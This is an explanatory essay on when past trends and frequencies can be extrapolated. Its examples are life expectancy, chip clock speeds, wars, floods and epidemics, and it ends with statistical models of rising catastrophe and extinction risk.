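The straight line on the chart makes growth look steadier than it was. The blog Nintil shows that world population still looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart even though its growth rate has halved. The United States is also an unusually favourable case for extrapolation. Income per person in Japan grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973, and extending that trend would have predicted more than ten times today's income.

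Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that total factor productivity across countries and periods grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that only the additive model gives useful long-term forecasts. If they are right, percentage growth in productivity will keep falling unless the yearly amount rises, as it seems to have done around 1830 and 1930. American income may have stayed near its exponential line despite this because people also became better educated and acquired more capital.

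### The record for life expectancy

In 1840, Swedish women had the highest life expectancy of any national population, at 45 years. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, plotted the highest national female life expectancy for each year since then and found that it had risen by three months a year for 160 years. This trend was linear, so the percentage growth rate fell as life expectancy rose.

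Experts repeatedly said that life expectancy was near its limit. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 65, although life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already higher. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* finds that such limits lasted less than five years on average. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that when a country's life expectancy seemed to level off, the country had just finished catching up or had lost the lead to another. In the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*, James Vaupel said that the rise in record life expectancy had been so linear that it was likely to continue.

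Record female life expectancy has risen more slowly than the trend since 2002, when Japanese women held the record at 85.2 years. Extending the trend would have put the record at almost 91 by 2024. In that year, life expectancy was 87.1 for Japanese women and around 88 for women in Hong Kong. For Japan, a forecast of no change from 2002 would have been more accurate than the trend.

Most other evidence also suggests that gains in life expectancy have slowed. *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) found that the healthiest countries gained 4.8 years in the 1950s but only 2.4 in the 2000s. Jay Olshansky predicted in 1990 that life expectancy would level off at around 85. In a 2024 study of the longest-lived populations, described in UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, he and his colleagues found an average gain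 of six and a half years since 1990 and concluded that the period of rapid increases is over. Their comparison ends in 2019, so the gain still averaged about 2.7 months a year, though the slowdown is clearer within the period than in this average.

Oeppen and Vaupel's distinction between leaders and laggards still matters. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe. Between the early 1990s and 2019, average yearly gains in life expectancy fell from about 100 days to 55 for men and from 72 to 35 for women. In the region with the longest-lived women, gains fell only from 56 days a year in the 1990s to 48 in the 2010s. Progress there was steady, but at barely half the rate of Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line.

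*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) used six methods to forecast life expectancy by birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. The forecast rise for later generations was 37% to 52% slower. At the old rate, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but in the forecasts no generation born up to 2000 reaches that average.

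They then tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are almost fully known. Average errors for the leading country ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 years, and some methods consistently predicted lifespans that were too short. The new forecasts for the first twenty generations fell 2.8 to 3.6 years below the old trend line. This bias could therefore explain some of the slowdown, or most of it for two of the five methods, but not all of it.

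The cause of the slowdown also makes it credible. More than half of it comes from deaths before the age of five, which are already in the records. Saving a small child adds many decades of life, but few small children still die in rich countries, so those gains in life expectancy can't be repeated. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues similarly that, over the whole record, progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than earlier progress against infections had, and that further gains depend on saving many more of the very old. The pace could rise again if researchers learned to slow ageing itself, but past data can't show whether that is possible, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* points out.

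### Aircraft, energy and computer chips

Some trends stop abruptly. The Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 207 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 570. Airliners now fly no faster than the 707, but they would fly at about 13,000 miles an hour if speeds had kept growing at the same rate. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

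American energy use per person grew by about 2% a year from 1949 to 1973. If that growth had continued, Americans would now use more than three times as much energy as they do. The oil price shocks of 1973 and 1979 broke the trend, and more efficient cars, homes and factories and a shift from heavy industry to services kept it from resuming. Energy use per person also levelled off in Britain and West Germany in the 1970s, and it has since fallen in all three countries. Incomes kept rising, so forecasts of energy use based on income would also have been too high.

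The clock speed of a processor is the number of basic steps it can take per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 in 2004, a doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have reached about 670,000 megahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processor that year reached 6,200. Engineers had previously lowered the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which kept the heat under control. By about 2004 they could not lower it much further without transistors leaking too much current, so faster chips would have overheated. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. In 2004, extrapolating the number of transistors could therefore have given a much more accurate forecast than extrapolating clock speed.

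Engineers understood the problem of drag well before 1958, and chip designers had worried about heat for years before clock speeds stalled. In both cases, the end of the trend was easier to predict from the physics than from the data. The oil embargo of 1973 was much harder to foresee.

### Why damped trends often win

Forecasters can allow for a slowdown without knowing its cause. A **damped trend** assumes that each future gain will be somewhat smaller than the last. If L is the latest level, b is the latest yearly gain and φ is a number below 1, the forecast for h years ahead is

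L + b(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

With a gain of 10 and φ = 0.9, the forecast rises by 79 instead of 200 over twenty years, and it never rises by more than 90.

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have held competitions that compare forecasting methods on large sets of mostly economic and business data. The fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 series. The average error was about 12.7% for a damped trend, which gradually flattens, and 13.8% for an undamped one. A method that assumed only seasonal variation and no trend had an error of 13.6%, so extending the trend without flattening it was slightly worse than ignoring it.

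Damping helps because the latest gain is partly luck, and an undamped forecast projects that luck into every future year. It also helps when growth is about to slow for reasons not visible in the data. But the competition's forecasts for yearly data reached only six years ahead, and damping can make forecasts worse when a trend lasts. If Farmer and Lafond had damped their solar forecast with φ = 0.9, they would have predicted $0.46 per watt for 2023, about twice the actual price. The right amount of damping depends on the kind of trend, and forecasters can best choose it by testing different amounts on similar records.

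### Reviews of long-range technology forecasts

Many technology forecasts list expected inventions instead of extending past trends. In 1967, the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In 2002, Richard Albright asked a panel of experts to judge the list. They considered about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which made it possible to foresee what people would be able to afford.

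Lists can also miss the most important inventions. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) examined the "breakthrough technologies" MIT's *Technology Review* picked in the early 2000s. Only four had reached yearly sales of more than $10 billion, compared with eight technologies the magazine had not picked.

In a 2013 review of many published forecasts, Shannon Fye and three colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. Forecasts gave dates that were too early about as often as too late, which is evidence against the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

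Such reviews can score only some of the forecasts people made. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for forecasts of ten years or more that could show how well people predict the distant future. Most were too vague to judge, and few came with probabilities. Even when a forecast was clear, it was often hard to find out what had happened or to say how well a simple rule would have predicted it. Published success rates therefore cover only the minority of forecasts clear enough to score, and nobody knows whether the rest did better or worse.

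### What the successful trends share

The trends that held usually resulted from the work of many people. Thousands of firms and laboratories made solar panels cheaper, so no single failure could stop the fall in price. Income in a large country also depends on too many people for one failure to stop its growth. The inputs, such as factories, researchers or years of schooling, were growing too, and no physical limit was close. Airliners and processors also improved through the work of many people, but both trends reached a limit that would have been expensive to overcome.

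A long record did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Thirty-three years of data were enough for a good ten-year forecast of solar prices, but the linear trend in life expectancy, which had held for 160 years, began to fail within two decades of being extrapolated.

A weakness of these comparisons is that people usually name a trend only after it has held. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, is a partial exception. In 1965, with about six years of data, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. Engineers came close, but he then changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, which is the rate that became famous.

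Suppose that every trend has a 3% chance of breaking each year. About 40% would survive thirty years, and a book about those survivors would contain many long, straight lines. Yet each survivor would still have a 3% chance of breaking in the next year, the same as a new trend, so the length of a trend's record would not help predict how much longer it will last.

How long a trend has lasted does help predict whether it will continue if some trends are more likely to break than others. Suppose that half have a 1% yearly chance of breaking and half have a 10% chance. A new trend has a 63% chance of lasting ten years. After thirty years, about 95% of the surviving trends are those with a 1% chance of breaking, and a survivor has an 87% chance of lasting another ten. To learn whether trends differ in this way, a forecaster has to follow a set of trends chosen before anyone knew which would last.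 Hindcasts like Farmer and Lafond's come close to this, since they include forecasts made just before a trend broke. But their records leave out technologies that didn't survive long enough for someone to collect years of prices, including those that never got beyond the laboratory.

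## Do past frequencies of wars, floods and epidemics still hold?

Forecasters get new figures for prices and incomes every year, so they can usually see that a trend has broken within a decade or two. A large war, flood or epidemic may come only once or twice in a lifetime. If its frequency halved or doubled, forecasters might not be able to tell from the record alone for a century or more.

### How long can a changed rate stay hidden?

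Five events in 200 years give an estimated rate of one in 40 years, or 0.025 a year. If events occur independently at a constant hazard rate h, the number of events in T years follows the **Poisson distribution**:

P(k events) = (hT)^k e^(−hT) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of no events is e^(−hT). Suppose an event used to happen every 40 years on average, and a forecaster suspects that the rate has halved to one in 80 years.

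| Quiet years | Chance at the old rate | Chance at the halved rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 80 | 14% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 120 | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 240 | 0.2% | 5% | 20 |

By the usual 5% standard, the quiet becomes surprising only after 120 years. Even then, someone who initially thought the rate was equally likely to have halved or stayed the same should be only 82% confident that it has halved. Someone who initially gave halving a 10% chance should be only 33% confident. Someone who started at even odds would need about 236 quiet years to become 95% confident.

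Even if the rate really halved, another event would probably interrupt such a long quiet spell, so the forecaster has to count events. In 800 years, the old rate produces 20 events on average and the halved rate 10. If the forecaster announces a change whenever there are 12 or fewer events, the chance of a false alarm is 4% and the chance of detecting a real halving is 79%. A doubling is easier to detect, but detecting it equally reliably still takes about 360 years.

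These waits depend on the number of events. If the event happened once a year, 20 years would be enough to detect a halving. Researchers can therefore learn faster by counting smaller, more common events, but they then have to assume something about how these relate to the large ones.

### Richardson's constant rate of war

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars between states from 1820 to 1945. He concluded that they broke out at a constant average rate, so a new war was equally likely in any year, however long the world had been at peace.

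He also found that the sizes of wars follow a **power law**, in which the share of wars with more than x deaths is proportional to x^(1−α) for some constant α. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims with modern data and methods in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) and in a chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Both claims held up well. For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α was about 1.53, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

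When sizes follow a power law, averages are unreliable. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law but have the same average as now. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring people in random order would find many tiny people in a row and might conclude that giants had died out.

### Pinker's decline and the reply from heavy tails

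In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that most kinds of violence have declined over the centuries and that wars between great powers have almost disappeared since 1945, a period historians call the **long peace**. Pinker credited democracy, trade and international organisations, among other causes. He knew Richardson's work and accepted that wars start at random moments, but events that happen at random can still become rarer.

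People have mistaken a period of peace for a lasting decline in war. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, quotes the nineteenth-century English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were becoming less frequent because his country had been at peace for nearly forty years. He had to make an exception for the Crimean War, which had just broken that peace. While he was writing, the Taiping Rebellion was also under way in China, where it killed some 20 million people.

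Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, made the statistical case against Pinker. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is 52%, so such a gap is weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

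The 93-year average includes centuries when the world had far fewer people. In the first century, 5 million deaths would have been about one person in forty. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled past deaths to today's population, conflicts of this size came every 35 years on average. At that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is 18%. That is still too high to rule out luck, but it makes a decline look more plausible.

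Cirillo and Taleb also argued that the recorded average understates how deadly wars are. In a power law, the rarest and largest events contribute much of the true average, and most samples contain too few of them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the largest conflicts and capped the possible deaths at the world's population. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the curve gave an average of 37 million deaths, about twice the recorded average.

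Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the claim that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing, which goes further than the evidence given for it. A 2015 article he co-wrote states more carefully that the data favour neither a change nor the absence of one.

### How much longer must the peace last?

Clauset tested whether the long peace would be surprising if nothing had changed since Richardson's time. He used a standard list of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and caused at least 1,000 battle deaths each. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He classified the deadliest quarter of these wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

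| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The Second World War falls in the earlier period because it began in 1939.

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from those of the 95 real wars, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. About 62% of these histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940, and about 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

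Clauset also extended the simulations past 2003 to see how long large wars would have to stay as rare as they had been since 1940 before the pattern became statistically significant. His 2018 article estimates that this would take at least another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, the pattern would reach statistical significance only a few decades sooner. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since started another large war by this definition. If the risk is constant, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

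A simpler calculation gives Pinker more support. If large wars had kept starting at the old rate of one every 6.2 years, about ten would have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%. But this treats the old rate as exactly known, and people chose the starting date after seeing the peace that followed. *Forecasting* compares this choice to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Clauset's test avoids choosing a date by counting a long peace wherever it falls in a simulated history. However, he drew the war sizes from the whole record, so his simulation of an unchanging world already includes data from the peaceful decades that may reflect a change.

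The test could also easily miss a halving in the rate of large wars, since there were only 24 in 181 years. Clauset acknowledges that the sample is small and that he can't rule out a change, though he thinks a dramatic one would have shown up. Adding civil wars would quadruple the sample, but he left them out because they have different causes and are usually smaller. He told Nautilus that a model that included where wars were fought, who fought them and why might make a change detectable sooner.

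A constant rate of war would be strange, because population, trade, weapons and the number of states have all changed enormously since 1823. Clauset calls this a mystery, but suggests that wars may have become more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia while Europe became peaceful. If so, the constant world rate is a coincidence, and forecasters have little reason to expect it to last.

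### Later tests that disagree

If the numbers of wars and deaths stay constant while the numbers of countries and people grow, the risk to each country and each person falls. When the number of states grows from 25 to 200, the number of pairs that could fight grows from 300 to 19,900, so the rate per pair falls by 98% if the number of wars stays the same. Clauset counted wars and deaths in absolute numbers, arguing that dividing deaths by world population assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

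*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examines wars from 1816 to 2007. It finds no decline in battle deaths per war, but it does find a decline from 1947 onwards when it divides those deaths by world population. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating how likely an average person is to die in battle, but it is less useful for judging whether another world war has become less likely.

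The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed with Pinker even after accounting for the growing number of states. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought. He found no long-term decline in this rate, although it fell sharply after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow very large once they had started.

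Other researchers have looked for **change points**, dates that divide a record into stretches with different statistics. They typically compare how well one distribution fits the whole record with how well separate distributions fit its parts, and accept a break only if the separate distributions fit sufficiently better. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues developed a version of this method for data with heavy tails. They found changes around 1910 and 1950 however they presented the data, and also around the 1830s and 1994. In a 2020 article, Céline Cunen, Nils Hjort and Håvard Nygård put the most likely break at 1965.

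These results are evidence that the rate and size distribution of wars have not stayed exactly constant since 1823. But breaks around 1910 and 1950 could mean that the era of the world wars was exceptional and the world has since returned to normal, rather than that war is in long-run decline. The disagreement over the date of the postwar change is also a reason for caution, because different methods should tend to find a large and lasting change at about the same time.

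### Nuclear weapons and the damage from a constant rate

Even if wars keep breaking out at the old rate, they may not do the same damage. The expected number of deaths per year is the rate of wars times the average number of deaths per war, and nuclear weapons could make wars rarer but deadlier on average. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no ancient war could have spread around the world, whereas people now have the technology to kill everyone.

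Suppose that before 1945 a great-power war came every 50 years on average and killed 20 million people, or 400,000 a year. Suppose that deterrence now makes such a war ten times as rare, but that the next one would kill 2 billion, or 4 million a year on average. The chance of eighty years without a great-power war is 20% at the old rate and 85% at the new one. Eighty years without such a war are therefore evidence for the second scenario, in which the expected number of deaths per year is ten times as high.

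Most of the wars in Clauset's record took place before nuclear weapons existed, and only one involved their use. If these weapons have changed the distribution of war sizes, the record would not show it until after a nuclear war. To estimate the damage from such a war, a forecaster needs evidence from outside the record, such as the number of warheads and what they would do to cities and harvests.

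### The 100-year flood

Engineers designing a dam or a flood wall must estimate how likely rare floods are. Their usual standard is the **100-year flood**, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any given year. The chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 26%, although the name misleads people into expecting one a century.

Many rivers have only a few decades of measurements, so engineers take the highest flow of each year, fit a curve to these peaks and extend it to the 1% level. This works only if every year's peak comes from the same distribution. One common curve is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that a year's peak exceeds x is

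1 − exp(−e^(−(x − m)/s))

where m sets the typical peak and s the spread. For a river with m = 1,000 and s = 200 cubic metres per second, the 100-year flood is 1,920. If every peak becomes 10% larger, m rises to 1,100 and s to 220, and the river exceeds 1,920 about once every 42 years.

Engineers could hardly detect this change from the record. Even if nothing changes, an estimate of the 100-year flood based on fifty years of measurements is uncertain by about 12% either way. If engineers counted only the floods above the old 100-year level, they would need roughly 500 years to detect the change as reliably as in the earlier example of the halved rate.

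### Is stationarity dead?

In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". Planners could adjust for the ways people had always altered rivers, such as building dams and cities, but global warming was now changing rainfall, snow and river flow everywhere. Milly's group argued that planners should stop assuming stationarity by default and that engineers should combine old measurements with climate models. They acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in the world's flood frequency had given mixed results.

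Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, replied that the slogan confuses change with non-stationarity, since a stationary process also varies over time. They divide a quantity such as river flow into two parts:

x(t) = d(t) + v(t)

Here v is ordinary stationary variation and d is a slower shift. If d is a known function of time, such as the effect of a city that will cover more of the valley every year, the process is non-stationary. If d varies unpredictably but its statistics are constant, the whole process is still stationary, though more variable than a short record suggests. They therefore propose calling a process non-stationary only if someone can predict the change deterministically, meaning from a known rule rather than from chance, and not just because the data trend upward.

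In this view, stationarity is a property of a model rather than of the river it describes. Someone who finds a trend in fifty years of floods and extends it may be extending the rising half of a long natural swing. A stationary model with slow swings would give a wider range of outcomes, which often reflects the uncertainty better. When a known cause has altered the river, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari advise engineers to "stationarize" the old data. For example, if a town has paved over a third of a valley, engineers can estimate the floods that past storms would cause there today and use those estimates as the record.

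*Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal* (2015) acknowledges that technology and population growth have accelerated environmental change. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether scientists can predict the effects of warming well enough to use the predictions in design. For some effects they can. Warmer air holds about 7% more water vapour per degree Celsius, which is a physical reason to expect heavier downpours, and seas rise as water warms and ice melts. River floods are harder to predict, since drier soil and less snow can offset heavier rain. By Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's own test, Milly's group has a good case for sea level and short storms but a weaker one for many rivers.

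Engineers have mostly kept the old statistics and adjusted the results. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014) criticized planners for still zoning floodplains with stationary concepts such as the 100-year flood. Under the American federal guidelines of 2018, engineers estimate flood frequency on the assumption that the statistics do not change over time, but include climate change where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify its effect. Australia's 2024 guidelines raise design rainfall by 8% per degree of warming for storms that last a day and by 15% for storms of an hour or less. In England, the Environment Agency publishes percentages, varying by area and decade, to add to peak river flows. These adjustments resemble what Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend, because they take the shape of the distribution from past records and use physics to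 correct it.

### Epidemics since 1600

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), the Italian hydrologist Marco Marani, with Katul and other colleagues, listed 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They measured intensity as annual deaths per thousand people worldwide, and had enough data to calculate it for 182 of the epidemics. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs have changed the course of epidemics since then.

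A single heavy-tailed curve fitted the intensities of very different diseases over three and a half centuries. On it, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. But the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold and rose and fell over long periods, so Marani and colleagues kept the intensity curve fixed and let the rate change. If F is the chance that an epidemic stays below some extreme intensity, and n epidemics occur in a year, the chance that at least one reaches it is

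1 − F^n ≈ n(1 − F)

Twice as many epidemics mean about twice the risk of an extreme one. Researchers therefore used hundreds of mostly small epidemics to estimate how the risk of a very large one has changed.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* uses a method that allows the rate of epidemics to change over time. The most intense epidemic in its data is the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which killed about 32 million people by a widely used estimate. Around 1918, an epidemic that intense could be expected once every 181 years. At the 2000 to 2019 rate of epidemics, it could be expected once every 879 years. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods, so it understates the danger in 1918 and overstates it today. These figures are revised. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more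 than doubled the article's original figure of 400 years for today.

Marani and colleagues warn that the risk could rise again because environmental change is bringing more animal diseases into contact with people. If the rate at which new diseases emerge tripled, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur about once every 292 years. They also assumed that COVID-19 would have killed eight times as many people without lockdowns and other precautions. The chance of an epidemic that severe during a hundred-year life is 17% at the recent rate of emergence and 44% if that rate triples.

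The extrapolation combines a recent count of epidemics with an intensity curve from before 1945, which it assumes still applies. That curve describes epidemics without modern medicine, while medicine and sanitation may already have prevented many epidemics in the period of the recent count. The tripling is also a trend forecast, since it assumes that the rise in disease emergence between 1940 and 2000 will continue in the coming decades. The curve also does not account for engineered pathogens.

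Errors in the death toll also affect estimates of how often epidemics occur. Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs once every 129 years, using about 2.5 million recorded deaths a year. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about three times that rate. On the same curve of frequency against intensity, an epidemic with that higher death rate would occur roughly once every 260 years.

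The estimates are least reliable for events far more extreme than any in the data. In a conference abstract written before the correction, Marani and colleagues calculated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine took only a year to arrive. Such a pandemic would be nearly ninety times as intense as that of 1918. No epidemic on their list was that intense, so the list can't be used to check whether the curve still holds there.

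### When to drop an old frequency

The researchers disagree about how much these rates have changed, but they give similar reasons for keeping or dropping an old frequency. A quiet spell or a rising line in a short record is weak evidence of a change by itself. The case is much stronger when a known cause acts on the rate and its effect can be estimated without relying on the same few rare events. The physics of moist air provides such an estimate for downpours, and counts of smaller epidemics provide one for pandemics, provided that the intensity curve holds.

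There is no comparable measure for war. Democracy, alliances and trade may reduce the risk, but nobody knows by how much, and Clauset notes that democracies can fail and alliances can break up. The old rate is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how often wars will begin, but not how many people the worst of them would kill.

A forecaster who drops an old frequency can still use much of the record. Engineers can adjust old flood records for changes in the valley, and Marani's group changed the estimated rate of epidemics but kept the distribution of their intensity. This is safer than using only the last few decades, which may contain no extreme event.

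Hydrologists still disagree about how much evidence is needed to conclude that flood frequency has changed, and the answer should depend partly on the consequences of being wrong. A new flood wall may stand for a century, so its designers can't wait five centuries for the record to confirm that floods have become more frequent. Building the wall 10% too high would waste some money, which is less serious than the flood that could result from building it too low. Designers can therefore reasonably act on a well-understood cause of more frequent floods before the change becomes statistically significant.

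## What if the yearly risk of catastrophe rises with technology?

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, as engineers can with floods, because there are none. The most direct evidence is that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. This puts a tight limit on the risk from natural causes, but a very loose one on the risk from dangers that people have created in the last century.

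### What humanity's age proves

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the natural extinction risk could be. At a constant yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10%, so a higher risk is unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 10% bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. The method covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and even natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because any of them could have caused extinction during that time.

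However, only survivors can do this calculation, so the long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long humans take to become able to study their own past. In the simplest model, the ability arises by chance at a constant yearly rate, and correcting for this survivor bias always raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because a species in great danger can develop science only if it does so quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science after a million, the few species that developed science would have taken about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find that their species had a short past.

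The bounds fail only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took 200,000 years, any species able to study its own risk would find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous its past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought this implausible, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Evidence from other species also supports the bounds. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species faces a yearly extinction risk of at most about 1 in 560,000, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

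The bounds don't cover new technologies, because a record of survival limits only the average risk over the whole period. Suppose the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000,000 until 1945 and has been 1 in 1,000 since. Humans would still have had a 75% chance of surviving from 200,000 years ago to 2026, so their survival is hardly evidence against a thousandfold increase. By the same 10% standard, surviving the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons rules out only risks above 2.8% a year, a limit about 2,500 times as high as the one for natural causes.

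Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think people now face more danger from their own technology than from nature, though they admit this is more speculative. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural bound. But 1962 was an unusual year, and one such crisis spread over 81 years adds a risk of between 1 in 240,000 and 1 in 160,000 a year, which is below the natural bound of 1 in 87,000. The comparison depends on how often such crises happen and on the guess that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction.

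### A growing number of dangerous actors

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asked how long a civilization can last once many people have the power to end it. In his model, n actors have this power and each has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of getting through T years is then

(1 − p)^(nT) ≈ e^(−npT)

and the hazard rate is always np. With 100 actors and a p of 0.00001, it is 0.1% a year. The chance of a catastrophe reaches 10% after about 105 years and 95% after about 3,000.

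In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) objected that the number of actors won't stay constant, because technology gets cheaper and more people can obtain it. In their unfinished draft, the number grows exponentially.

If there are n actors today and their number grows at rate k, there are ne^(kt) after t years, and the hazard rate is npe^(kt). Adding up the hazard from now until year T gives the cumulative hazard:

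H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ npe^(kt) dt = (np/k)(e^(kT) − 1)

The chance of at least one catastrophe by then is 1 − e^(−H(T)), which reaches 95% when H is about 3. Solving for T gives the time until the cumulative hazard reaches any level H:

T = (1/k) ln(1 + kH/(np))

If a civilization would have a median lifetime of 600 years with a constant number of actors, 1% annual growth in that number cuts the median to about 195 years.

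Shovelain and Turchin plotted a different formula:

1 − (1 − p)^(Te^(kT))

They started with one actor and used p = 0.00001 and k = 0.5. The exponent should be the number of years each actor has had the technology, added up over all actors. Instead, the draft multiplies the final number of actors by the whole period, as if everyone who has the technology in year 20 had already had it in year 0. The two men suspected a problem, since they left a note in the text asking why they can't put the growing number into the formula for a constant one. They can't because there were fewer actors in earlier years. A more general formula in the draft avoids the mistake by multiplying together the chances of surviving each year.

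The growth rate is also wrong. The text says the number of actors doubles every two years, which requires a k of about 0.347. With k = 0.5, it doubles every 1.4 years.

| Version | Years until a 5% chance | Years until a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| As plotted | 12.1 | 19.3 |
| With the number of actors corrected | 15.7 | 23.8 |
| With the doubling time corrected too | 21.6 | 33.3 |

Shovelain and Turchin put illustrative dates on their curve, with 2010 as year 0. The chance of a catastrophe rises from 5% to 95% between about 2022 and 2029 on the plotted curve, and between about 2032 and 2043 on the corrected one. Neither curve is a real forecast, because both assume a single initial actor and a risk of 1 in 100,000, and nobody measured either.

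### What survives the correction

The corrected model still supports the draft's main conclusion that, when the number of actors grows exponentially, the chance of catastrophe goes from slight to overwhelming within a few doublings. A rise from 5% to 95% requires a 58-fold increase in cumulative hazard, which takes just under six doublings almost regardless of the starting values. If each actor were ten times less dangerous, the catastrophe would come only 3.3 doublings later. Shovelain and Turchin called the period of the rise from 5% to 95% a "dangerous decade". It lasts about twelve years with two-year doublings and about two centuries with 35-year doublings.

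They compared the pattern to human ageing. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years, and in rich countries about nine in ten deaths occur between about age 50 and the late nineties, a span that also covers about six doublings.

The same hazard today can lead to very different futures, depending on how fast it grows. Every row of the next table starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year.

| How the yearly hazard changes | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 95% |
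|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at 0.1% | 105 | 693 | 2,996 |
| It rises by 0.1 points every 35 years | 58 | 188 | 424 |
| It doubles every 35 years | 57 | 136 | 207 |
| It doubles every 2 years | 10 | 16 | 20 |

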